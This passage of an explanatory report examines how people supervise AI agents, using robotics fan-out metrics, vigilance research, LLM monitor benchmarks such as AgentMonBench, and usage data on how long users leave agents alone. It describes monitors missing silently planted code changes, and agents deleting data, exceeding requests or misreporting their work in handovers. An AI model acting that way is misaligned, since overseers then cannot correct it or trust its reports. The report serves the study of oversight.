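Sheridan's approach suits AI agents better than Senders's. Senders's approach assumes a smooth signal with a highest frequency, but an agent can read files for ten minutes and then delete a database with its next tool call. Sheridan's formula needs only an estimate of how quickly what the supervisor last saw goes out of date, though for an agent that estimate may be little more than a guess.

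### Why people monitor poorly

The sampling models assume that a person who looks will notice what matters. Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s gave an early reason to doubt this. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call a loss of vigilance.

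In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a plant partly because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are poor at this monitoring, and the operator loses the skill of running the process through lack of practice. When the automation does fail, the situation is probably unusual and needs more skill than normal. A developer who no longer writes much code is in a similar position when an agent gets stuck on a difficult fault.

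Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether passive monitoring slows people down when they have to take over. Their participants chose routes in a simulated car-navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Automation ranged from none, to advising or asking for consent, to making every choice. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide alone.

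In Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after it failed than people who had worked by hand. Intermediate levels of automation caused a smaller delay. People under full automation registered the basic facts about as well but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the cause was probably the switch from actively processing information to passively receiving it. If they are right, showing people more data would not solve the problem. Navigation is much simpler than checking an agent's code, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how large it would be with an agent.

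*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews later research on remote supervision. The time available to intervene is consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well people take over, and often matters more than experience.

### Waiting for an agent

Many people who use agents don't watch them for long enough to lose vigilance. The KAIST developers treated waiting as a separate stage. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied "micro-waits", which typically last from 15 seconds to several minutes. They first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily: four software engineers, four designers and four researchers.

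Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch errors. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running record difficult to follow, and watching felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work during waits, and seven used their phones or social media. They could not predict whether a run would take seconds or much longer, so they found it hard to choose something else to do.

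The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat panel beside the agent's own. A language model in Sidecar reads the agent's record and lists decisions that the user's instruction did not specify, such as a formula for the number of dishes at a shared meal. It also suggests ideas to explore. The user can ask it questions and prepare the next instruction, but Sidecar cannot change the agent's work.

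Sixteen people from a large technology company tested Sidecar. Eight made short videos and eight built small web applications. Each person did one task of about 15 minutes with Sidecar and another without it, and the researchers balanced the order. Median waits were similar in the two conditions, at 72 and 76 seconds. People left the agent's tab during 7 of 63 waits with Sidecar, compared with 26 of 56 without it. They spent 13 percent of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35 percent without it.

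| Median rating on a 7-point scale | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Attention felt fragmented | 6 | 3 |
| Made progress during the wait | 2 | 5 |
| Felt involved in what the agent was doing | 3.5 | 5 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4 | 6 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Some of the extra mental effort went into thinking about the task, which participants welcomed. The rest went into interpreting Sidecar's suggestions and working out how they related to the agent's work. Suggestions about steps too far ahead were particularly tiring. One designer received questions about an algorithm, although she had deliberately left such matters to the agent and wanted to hear about spacing and fonts.

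Six participants using Sidecar noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted something else, and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person did not understand what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared.

The evidence that Sidecar kept people's attention on the task is fairly good, because it comes from activity logs as well as ratings. The case that it improved oversight is weaker, since Pu and colleagues did not measure how many errors people caught or how good the finished work was. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest, which might fade with regular use. Many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code, and someone who does this will miss any decision that Sidecar leaves out.

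### Finding the decisions that matter

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can find the decisions in an agent's work that a person should check. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts, all based on software projects.

| Part | What the researchers did | What the monitor has to find | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Deleted several requirements from the task document | Behaviour in the code that the document no longer specifies | How to score an unanswered question |
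| SilentSwap | Changed five behaviours in the code, while every existing test still passed | The changes | Similar answers count as correct, instead of only exact matches |
| FeedbackTrace | Cut off the record of a real session before the user objected | The decision that led to the objection | Deleting saved data during a clean-up |

Eight language models acted as monitors. On the 100 real sessions in FeedbackTrace, they scored between 0.26 and 0.59 on three measures, where 1 is perfect. On SilentSwap, they scored between 0.13 and 0.69. They therefore missed, or only partly identified, many of the decisions. Low scores on SilentSwap are especially concerning because developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took passing tests as proof that code was correct.

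Sun and colleagues then organised the record before the monitor read it. Their program grouped each instruction with the actions and responses that followed, and linked every item to its source. This raised 22 of the 24 FeedbackTrace scores, usually by less than 0.1. With the organised record, the best score was 0.61.

FeedbackTrace counts only decisions that a user objected to. It has no correct answer for harmful choices that the user never noticed, and a monitor would be most useful for catching those. SilentSwap avoids this problem because the researchers planted the changes, although planted changes may differ from an agent's natural mistakes.

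AgentMonBench did not test people, so it can't show whether they would do better. Other evidence gives little reason to expect people to do well with a long record. Interviewees in the micro-wait study struggled to pick out key decisions even when they paid close attention. Pu and colleagues also cite a finding by Fernandes and colleagues that wordy reasoning records can impair people's performance and leave them with a poor idea of how well they are doing. In Anthropic's test, most people approved a clearly dangerous command even when it appeared alone in a permission request.

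Monitoring software can scan every line without fatigue, so it is still useful for showing a person where to look. But at these scores, an empty list of concerns is weak evidence that the agent made no important decisions.

### Whether there is time to intervene

Noticing a problem helps only if the person can still prevent the harm:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to irreversible harm

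Suppose an agent takes one action every 2 seconds, and its owner needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake, understand it and stop the agent. The agent takes 15 actions in that time. The owner can undo them if they are edits in a test copy, but not if each one deletes a customer's record and there is no backup.

The 30-second response time applies only if the owner is watching. If the owner looks only once a minute, the mistake may go unseen for up to another minute, and 45 actions pass. To meet the condition, the interval between looks can be no longer than the time to harm minus the 30-second response. If a mail service holds messages for five minutes before sending them, the owner can look every four and a half minutes. If it holds them for 40 seconds, the owner has to look every 10 seconds, and few people could keep that up for an hour. If it holds them for less than 30 seconds, even constant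 watching is too slow.

The time to harm starts at the first visible sign of the mistake, which may appear well before the harmful action. An agent might write a faulty deletion script five minutes before running it. An owner who reads the script has five minutes to respond, while one who sees only the deletions has almost none. Software that flags the script as soon as it appears would shorten the time to notice, but the owner would still have to understand the problem.

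Acting also takes longer than pressing a button if the agent has started other programs. Those programs may keep running after the agent stops, so the time to act has to include stopping them.

Slowing the agent down can give the owner more time. If the software allows only one deletion every 10 seconds, the owner loses three customers instead of 15 during the 30-second response. Deleting 2,100 customers would then take nearly six hours, so such a limit is practical only for small jobs or for the first few actions of a large one.

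The time available to intervene may also shrink when a person most needs it. Richard and colleagues describe an imagined military system that continuously reassigns tasks as the condition of its units changes. The officers overseeing it have the least time when the operation is moving fastest, so a response time measured in a calm test would overstate their control.

The owner should replace live monitoring with an approval or an automatic stop when the condition fails. Stops set in advance are also better when the problem is rare and easy to define, such as a payment above a fixed limit, because software can check for it every time and a person would soon stop paying attention. Live monitoring is more useful when the work is reversible and the owner can't describe the mistake in advance. The participant who wanted a different game could not have written a stopping condition, but recognised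 the problem when they saw the game take shape.

### Taking over and resuming

Stopping the agent does not put the owner in control, because the owner may not know what state the work is in. Suppose the owner stops the deletion of 2,100 old customers after 640. To take over, the owner needs to know:

- what is still running or about to happen, for example that the mail service will send 640 account-closure messages in four minutes
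- what has changed, according to a count of the actual records
- what remains unfinished, including any record that is only partly deleted
- why the agent stopped and what it would have done next
- what it assumed without being told, for example that people who bought only by telephone had no orders
- how to reverse the changes, and which ones are permanent

The handover should list the pending messages first, because the owner has only four minutes to cancel them. The software rather than the agent should prepare the factual parts, since an agent that has misunderstood the job may also describe it wrongly.

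The handover should also separate what the agent observed from what it inferred. Richard and colleagues imagine another scenario in which an AI system maintains a picture of a military situation while officers change shifts. It passes on earlier inferences and observations without marking which is which, so the new officer cannot tell how reliable the picture is. An agent could cause the same confusion by reporting "this customer has never bought anything" when it had only found no orders in the web shop's database.

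Control then has to pass back to the agent. If the owner has restored 50 customers by hand, the agent's earlier list is out of date, and the agent could delete them again. SUPERMAN's operators had a similar problem when the master and slave arms were in different positions. Before resuming, the agent should reread the records and show the owner what it intends to do.

All of this takes time, so it isn't always sensible to interrupt an agent whose work is reversible. If *p* is the chance that the agent is on the wrong track, *S* is the time an early stop would save if it is, and *R* is the time needed to stop, check and resume, an interruption is worthwhile when

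*p* · *S* > *R*

Suppose the owner needs five minutes to understand the state of the work, and the agent needs two minutes to resume it. If a wrong approach would waste 40 minutes, the owner should interrupt only if the chance that the approach is wrong is above 17.5 percent. If it would waste only ten minutes, that chance has to be above 70 percent.

Checking on an agent interrupts whatever else the owner is doing. Research on interruptions usually measures how long people take to resume a task they have left. Pu and colleagues found that leaving an agent was different because it might finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. Six of their 16 participants described breaking off a side task to check on it. The owner can check less often if the software sends an alert when the agent finishes or needs help, but will keep checking if the alerts are unreliable.

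## Neglect tolerance, interaction time and fan-out in robotics

The longer a person can safely look away from one machine, the more machines that person can run. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich turned this idea into formulas based on how long a single robot can work without its operator and how much of the operator's time it then needs.

### The neglect curve and the recovery curve

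Suppose an operator sends a simple robot across a field of trees and rocks. The robot travels in whatever direction the operator sets and stops at the first obstacle. Just after an instruction, it moves towards its goal at full speed. The longer the operator ignores it, the more likely it is to have stopped, so its average speed over many trials falls. The robot's neglect curve is a graph of its performance against the time since the operator last attended to it.

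To get a single number from the curve, somebody has to choose the lowest acceptable performance. Neglect tolerance (NT) is the time until the curve crosses that threshold. If 60 percent of full speed is acceptable and the robot's average speed falls to 60 percent after 8 minutes, NT is 8 minutes.

A matching curve shows how performance recovers when the operator returns. According to *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005), performance may keep falling at first, because the operator needs a moment to understand the robot's situation, and then climb. The paper defines interaction time (IT) as the average time the operator needs to bring the robot back to its best performance.

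Harder tasks can change both NT and IT. More rocks per square metre shorten NT because the robot meets an obstacle sooner, but a larger field with the same rock density does not change it. Sensor errors, moving obstacles and rough ground also make the task harder. IT tends to rise with difficulty because the operator needs longer to plan the robot's next move.

A high neglect tolerance (NT) does not always mean better performance. A slower robot takes longer to reach a rock, so the operator can ignore it for longer, but it also takes longer to reach its goal.

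### From two times to a number of robots

A robot that needs IT minutes of attention and then runs alone for NT minutes takes up this share of its operator's time:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

The rest is free time:

free time = 1 − attention demand

If all the robots are alike, the operator's whole time is enough for

fan-out = 1 / attention demand = NT / IT + 1

With a neglect tolerance of 8 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes, attention demand is 20 percent, free time is 80 percent and fan-out is 5. The operator spends the first 2 minutes on one robot, the next 2 on another, and finishes with the fifth at minute 10, when the first robot's 8 minutes run out. With six robots, the operator would get back to the first one two minutes late.

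For a team of different robots, Crandall and colleagues require each robot's NT to be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose three robots each need 2 minutes of attention, and the first has an NT of 3 minutes while the other two have NTs of 20 minutes. Together they take up 58 percent of the operator's time, but the team fails the rule because the other two robots need 4 minutes between them, which is longer than the first robot's NT. The operator could still manage by returning to the first robot after dealing with each of the others, so the rule is stricter than necessary.

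Doubling NT or halving IT would each raise the fan-out in the example from 5 to 9. In practice, a change to one often affects the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic and can then work alone for a long time. If using formal logic tripled NT to 24 minutes but raised IT to 8 minutes because the instructions were hard to write, fan-out would fall to 4.

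### Machines that wait for the operator

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) often have to wait. They add the waiting time, WT, to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

```
performance
|_____                      _____
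|     \                    /
|......\................../.....  threshold
|       \________________/
|
|<-NT-->|<--WT-->|<--IT-->|      time -->
```

In the example, 3 minutes of waiting reduces fan-out from 5 to 8/5 + 1 = 2.6, so the operator can manage only two robots.

A machine may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help, which Cummings and Mitchell call a loss of situation awareness. Quicker interactions shorten the queue but do little when the operator has not noticed the problem. An alarm could help in that case, unless the operator is already too busy to respond.

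Queues form even when the operator has enough time on average, because machines do not need help at regular intervals. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) also distinguishes average demand from the simultaneous demands that cause bottlenecks. In a standard machine-repair model where NT and IT are exponentially distributed with means of 8 and 2 minutes, each robot in a team of five waits about 2.5 minutes for attention on average, compared with about 55 seconds in a team of three. Using WT measured with one team size to predict WT for another is therefore risky.

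Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. If each robot takes 20 percent of an operator's time, that limit would allow three robots rather than the five that would take up all of it.

The corrected formula is only approximate. It counts the time a machine spends waiting as time the operator spends on that machine, but an operator who has missed a problem is free to do other things. While a machine waits in a queue, the operator is working on another machine, so the formula counts that time twice. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction.

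### Races with simulated robots

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. They first measured NT by giving each robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. This gave a much longer NT than they saw when people operated the robots. Operators redirected robots that were heading for dead ends, and they set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones.

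Olsen and Wood therefore replaced NT with activity time (AT), the average time from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. The formula became

fan-out = AT / IT

If a robot keeps moving while the operator instructs it, AT equals IT + NT, and the formula is unchanged. If the robot stands still during the instruction, AT equals NT, and only four of the five robots in the earlier example would be moving at any time.

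The researchers could not measure IT directly because much of it is spent thinking, so they counted the active robots at regular intervals and used the average as the fan-out. They then divided AT by fan-out to get what they called interaction effort. If the formula was right, interaction effort should stay the same for robots of different ability as long as the controls did not change.

Many of the first participants collected their payment without trying very hard, so Olsen and Wood held races with cash prizes. In each competition, eight people ran eight races. Each person had 18 robots to find ten targets, far more than anyone could use. "Simple" robots stopped at the first obstacle, "bounce" robots slid past small ones, and "plan" robots planned a route around anything within range of their sensors.

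| Robot | Area covered by obstacles | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Smarter robots and easier mazes raised fan-out, while interaction effort showed no statistically significant difference between robots. This supports the formula less than it seems to, because the formula holds almost by definition. Fan-out here is the average number of active robots, so dividing activity time by fan-out gives the average time between commands. People gave commands at about the same pace whichever robots they had, so smarter robots raised fan-out mainly by running longer on each command.

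The pattern did not hold when people had to concentrate on one robot. In another competition, people had to scroll around the maze because the display was smaller. Interaction effort rose by about a quarter for the bounce and plan robots but by 46 percent for the simple ones, whose fan-out was only 1.12. Olsen and Wood noticed that people with simple robots spent most of their time entering commands and little of it planning.

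As the bounce robots became five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Interaction effort probably fell partly because people running fewer robots spend less time choosing between them and remembering what each one is doing. The fastest simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, which means operators could not keep even one moving all the time.

### Predicting a team's performance from one robot

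Crandall and colleagues measured the neglect and recovery curves. In their first study, 40 students guided a simulated robot through mazes. After each period of attention, the software made them leave the robot for a set time and either guide a second robot or do arithmetic. The researchers varied the length of the absence to measure how far performance fell and how quickly it recovered.

One experiment compared joystick, point-to-point and waypoint control of a robot. In point-to-point control, the operator tells the robot what to do at the next junction, while in waypoint control the operator gives it a series of places to visit. In a moderately complex maze, the robot with waypoints was still working at about 40 percent of its capacity after 30 seconds of neglect. With the other controls, it had almost or completely stopped making progress by then.

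In a smaller study with eight people and a real robot in a condemned building, waypoint control still tolerated neglect better, but point-to-point control reached higher peak performance. The robot could not locate itself precisely, so it sometimes misplaced the waypoints. This is a good reason not to rely on simulated NT values for a real machine.

In the most important test, Crandall and colleagues checked whether measurements from one robot could predict a whole team's performance. They first obtained curves from 13 people for point-to-point control and for a more independent robot that explored and planned its own path. From these curves, they predicted how long teams of three robots would take to collect nine goals, for all four combinations of the two kinds of control and at three levels of maze complexity. Another 24 people then operated these robot teams.

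Predicted and actual times agreed closely in the simplest mazes. In complex mazes, teams with two or three point-to-point robots finished much sooner than predicted. The prediction assumed that each robot worked independently, but any robot could collect any goal. Operators placed the robots in different parts of the maze and moved whichever was nearest each new goal, leaving the others idle.

Even so, the predictions ranked the teams in almost the right order. They are therefore more reliable for choosing between designs than for estimating how long a job will take. The experiment used only teams of three, so it did not test whether performance stops improving at the predicted fan-out.

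### Four aircraft and unnoticed problems

To measure waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Most participants had military and flying experience, though none had operated UAVs professionally. The aircraft flew their planned routes automatically. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the orders to arm and fire.

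Three people used each of four versions of the software:

- The manual version showed the schedule as a table of text.
- The passive version showed it as a timeline.
- The active version added warnings about busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them.
- The "superactive" version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Each person completed one 30-minute session with seven changes of plan and another with 13. Waits averaged 264 seconds when a problem went unnoticed, 35 seconds in the queue and 82 seconds while the operator worked out and sent a solution. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

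When Cummings and Mitchell included wait times in the formula, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by up to 67 percent, and by 36 percent even in the superactive version. Automating the weapons left the operator with fewer decisions but did not ensure that the operator would notice when a route needed changing.

The active version was intended to reduce the workload, but it caused particular trouble in the harder session. Operators became absorbed in the computer's suggestions for smoothing the schedule and overlooked other problems, which built up into long queues late in the session. Following a suggestion also sometimes created a new conflict.

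This is good evidence that waiting can matter more than interaction time, but weak evidence for any particular number of aircraft an operator can handle. The researchers always used four aircraft, so they calculated the capacity rather than testing it by adding or removing aircraft. With only three people per version, individual differences could also have affected the comparison. The software counted a problem as unnoticed when an aircraft needed help and the operator was inactive, but some of those operators may have been silently thinking about the problem.

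Estimates from other studies vary widely. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, report that one operator could control up to 12 cruise missiles, eight loitering search weapons or five combat aircraft. They doubt that the figures are comparable, because the studies differed in what they counted as control and how much they automated. The missile operators only had to manage the mission, since the missiles handled their own flight and navigation. A fan-out figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the task.

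### What the numbers leave out

Changing the threshold can change fan-out considerably, even for the same robot and operator. Suppose performance starts at 100 percent and falls by 5 percentage points a minute. A threshold of 60 percent gives an NT of 8 minutes, while 80 percent gives 4 minutes. If IT stays at 2 minutes, fan-out is 5 at the lower threshold and 3 at the higher one.

Crandall and colleagues deal with this by calculating attention demand and average performance for many thresholds and plotting one against the other. A designer can then see how much performance they would give up for each reduction in workload. In the real building, waypoints demanded less attention, but point-to-point control gave better performance. The designer still has to decide which trade-off is acceptable.

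Fan-out can be misleading in either direction when robots depend on each other. The operators with three robots did better than predicted because one robot could do another's work. Robots can also get in each other's way. When Olsen and Wood started all their robots in one corner, there was too little unexplored ground nearby to keep many of them busy. Spreading the robots around the edge solved this in the experiment, but a real search team may have only one way into a building.

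Averages also hide rare, severe failures. During the Iraq war, US Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The system fired unless its operators vetoed the decision within about 15 seconds, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that the displays were confusing and often wrong. A system that takes so little of its operators' time could have a very high fan-out. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also describe an experiment in which operators got used to accepting an aircraft's proposals, which were usually correct, and attacked more objects that were not targets when the level of automation was higher.

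Crandall and colleagues suggest a different kind of threshold, such as being 90 percent confident that the robot will not fail. This can make NT much shorter. If a robot is equally likely to fail at any moment and runs for 8 minutes on average, the operator can be 90 percent confident only for the first 51 seconds. With an IT of 2 minutes, fan-out drops from 5 to 1.4. Even 90 percent is far too low when a failure could cause a serious accident, because the robot could still fail in one period of neglect in ten.

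Switching time is harder to include because it grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide each interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as a command. Choosing takes longer with more robots, and so does remembering what each one was doing. Suppose IT is 1.5 minutes plus 0.1 minutes per robot. With an NT of 8 minutes, fan-out is still 5. Doubling NT raises it to only 8, whereas the basic formula, with IT fixed at 2 minutes, gives 9.

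Software can reduce these problems by directing the operator to the robot that most needs help, but a poor rule for choosing the robot may make them worse. If the software always selects the robot making the least progress, it may keep sending the operator to one with a broken wheel. An operator who doesn't know why the software chose a robot may also take longer to understand that robot's situation.

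Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, argue that NT and IT alone do not fully describe a robot's performance. Two robots may both fall below the threshold after 8 minutes, although one works at full speed until the last minute and the other declines steadily. Crandall and Cummings therefore also measure average performance during neglect and during interaction. To assess how well operators divide their attention, they measure the time taken to choose the next robot and how often the operator makes the best choice.

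All these measures describe a typical session, so they can't show when a particular operator is about to fall behind. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, adapted fan-out into a time-varying model that predicts workload during supervision. This suits an operator whose machines run smoothly for ten minutes and then all need help at the same time.

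## Neglect tolerance and interaction time applied to AI agents

An operator could usually see that a neglected robot had stopped making progress. A neglected AI agent tends to look busy or report that it has finished, whether or not its work is right. Measuring an agent's neglect tolerance therefore requires someone to judge the quality of its work, because a log of running times does not record it.

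### How to measure each quantity

| Quantity | How to measure it on an AI agent | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect tolerance | The longest interval between checks at which the finished work still meets a set standard | The choice of standard and of tasks |
| Interaction time | The time a person needs to read the work, decide what is wrong and write the next instruction | It looks short if the reviewer misses errors |
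| Waiting time | The time from the agent's stopping or asking a question until a person turns to it | It leaves out time the agent spends waiting for other software |

Suppose the web-shop agent works for 12 minutes and then asks a question. The owner notices the question 6 minutes later and takes 4 minutes to read the work and reply. Software can log all three times, but the 12 minutes are not the agent's neglect tolerance. The agent may have gone wrong in the second minute, or it might have worked well for another hour without asking.

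The standard should also cover effects on later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten coding agents on requests that built on earlier changes. When the earlier code was verified, agents did almost as well building on an agent's work as on a developer's, within 4 percentage points for every model. When it was unverified, all ten failed far more often. An agent's first job can therefore look acceptable and still cause the next one to fail.

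### Varying the interval between checks

A direct test of neglect tolerance would keep the agent and the jobs the same and vary only how often a person looks:

1. The researcher chooses jobs that take the agent at least two hours, and sets the standard for acceptable work in advance.
2. A random draw assigns each run a check every 5, 15 or 45 minutes, or a single check at the end.
3. At each check, a person reviews the new work and may redirect the agent. Software records how long this takes.
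4. Experts who do not know the interval judge the finished work.
5. Neglect tolerance is the longest interval at which, say, 90 percent of the runs are acceptable.

The reviewers should be ordinary users, because the result depends on what they notice. The experiment would also need many runs. With 100 runs at each interval, a measured rate of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

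Nobody seems to have done this with human reviewers. The nearest equivalent is *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model as the checker. A coding agent attempted 300 bug-fixing tasks, and the checker read the agent's recent work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and added advice. The paper reports results separately for the 145 tasks the agent had solved without a checker and the 155 it had failed.

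On the tasks the agent had failed, the success rate fell from 24 percent (37 tasks) with a check every 3 steps to 14 percent (22 tasks) with a check every 15. On the tasks it had solved, success stayed at 88 percent or higher at every interval. Neglect tolerance therefore depended heavily on the task. With a success threshold of 80 percent, it was at least 15 steps for the tasks the agent had solved, but success on the others was far below the threshold even with a check every 3 steps.

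A supervisor does not know in advance which kind of task the agent has, so Wang and colleagues built a system that adjusts the interval between checks during the run. It waits longer after each check that shows the agent is on course, and returns to frequent checks when the agent is stuck or about to make things worse. With this system, the agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it did alone.

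The checker in the interval test was GPT-5.2, while the agent used the weaker GPT-5-mini, so some of the benefit of frequent checks may have come from getting more advice from a model that was better at programming. A human reviewer might know more about what the owner wants, but would also get tired.

Agents can check their own work too. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) followed agents through a series of tasks and found that those that had checked more often were less likely to give a wrong or missing answer on the next task, with 18 percent lower odds for each standard deviation of extra checking. The study was observational, so agents that checked more may have differed in other ways, and it provides little evidence about how often a person should check.

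### How long Claude Code users leave the agent alone

There is much more data on how long people actually leave agents alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents other companies built on Anthropic's models. It measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests the fall was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

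The earlier rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that users' growing trust and more ambitious work contributed to it, along with better models. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The staff figures support this better than the longer turns do because they include a measure of success. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

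People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5 percent of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Approvals were also the default at the time, so some of the change may come from people adjusting their settings.

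Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification, and did so more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons in samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
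| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could now carry on without help | 7% |
| To request passwords, keys or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure. Anthropic cautions that the questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moments. The data also cannot show how often Claude guessed when it should have asked.

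In a developer survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 percent of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or changed more than they had requested (51 percent). An agent can do any of these without producing an error message, so its running time alone would not reveal them.

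Later figures suggest that the longest runs have grown. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Anthropic's chart shows a rebound after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on data from companies that use Jellyfish's software, reports a median Claude Code run of 1 minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. With Claude Opus 4.7, the 99.9th percentile briefly exceeded 150 minutes before settling near 90. Jellyfish studied different users and included idle time, so the difference between its figures and Anthropic's doesn't measure growth alone.

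Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions instead of minutes. It covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, which typically had about four turns each. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, but the number varied with the user's expertise, from about five for people Claude rated as novices at the task to 12 for experts. The share of sessions that at least partly succeeded also rose, from 77 percent for novices to over 90 percent for people rated intermediate or above.

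### Why turn length is not neglect tolerance

A turn's length depends on what the user allowed and how much work there was, so it doesn't show when quality fell. If the shop owner asks for a spelling correction, the turn may end after 20 seconds because the job is finished, even though the agent's neglect tolerance on such work could be hours. In a 45-minute turn, the agent might misread the owner's request after four minutes and produce unacceptable work for the remaining 41.

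Turn length also depends on how fast the model produces text and how long the agent waits. Anthropic offers a mode that produces text 2.5 times as fast, which could shorten a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes with no change in the work. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests, and another that ran a check every ten minutes and produced no output. Jellyfish also found that in 83 percent of the longest turns, people were involved for at most 30 percent of the time, but it could not determine how this affected the quality of the code.

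METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a measure that does account for success. This measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, fit a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and find where the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent.

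| Measure | Whose time it counts | What ends it | Does it depend on quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn length | The agent's | The agent stops or the user interrupts | No |
| Time horizon | A skilled person's | The success rate falls to a stated level | Yes |
| Neglect tolerance | The agent's | Quality falls below a threshold | Yes |

Anthropic's February study notes that METR's 50 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted 42 minutes. The two figures are compatible because the horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and an agent might finish the same task in much less time. For the same reason, a 16-hour horizon does not mean the owner can leave an agent alone for 16 hours. In METR's tests, the agent also works by itself, whereas in practice it can ask questions and users can correct it.

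### What a higher success rate does to the horizon

Most owners would want an agent to succeed much more than half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple way to estimate the horizon at higher success rates. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human task time, as if a task were a chain of small steps and any failed step ruined the whole. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-day tasks. The horizon at success rate *p* is

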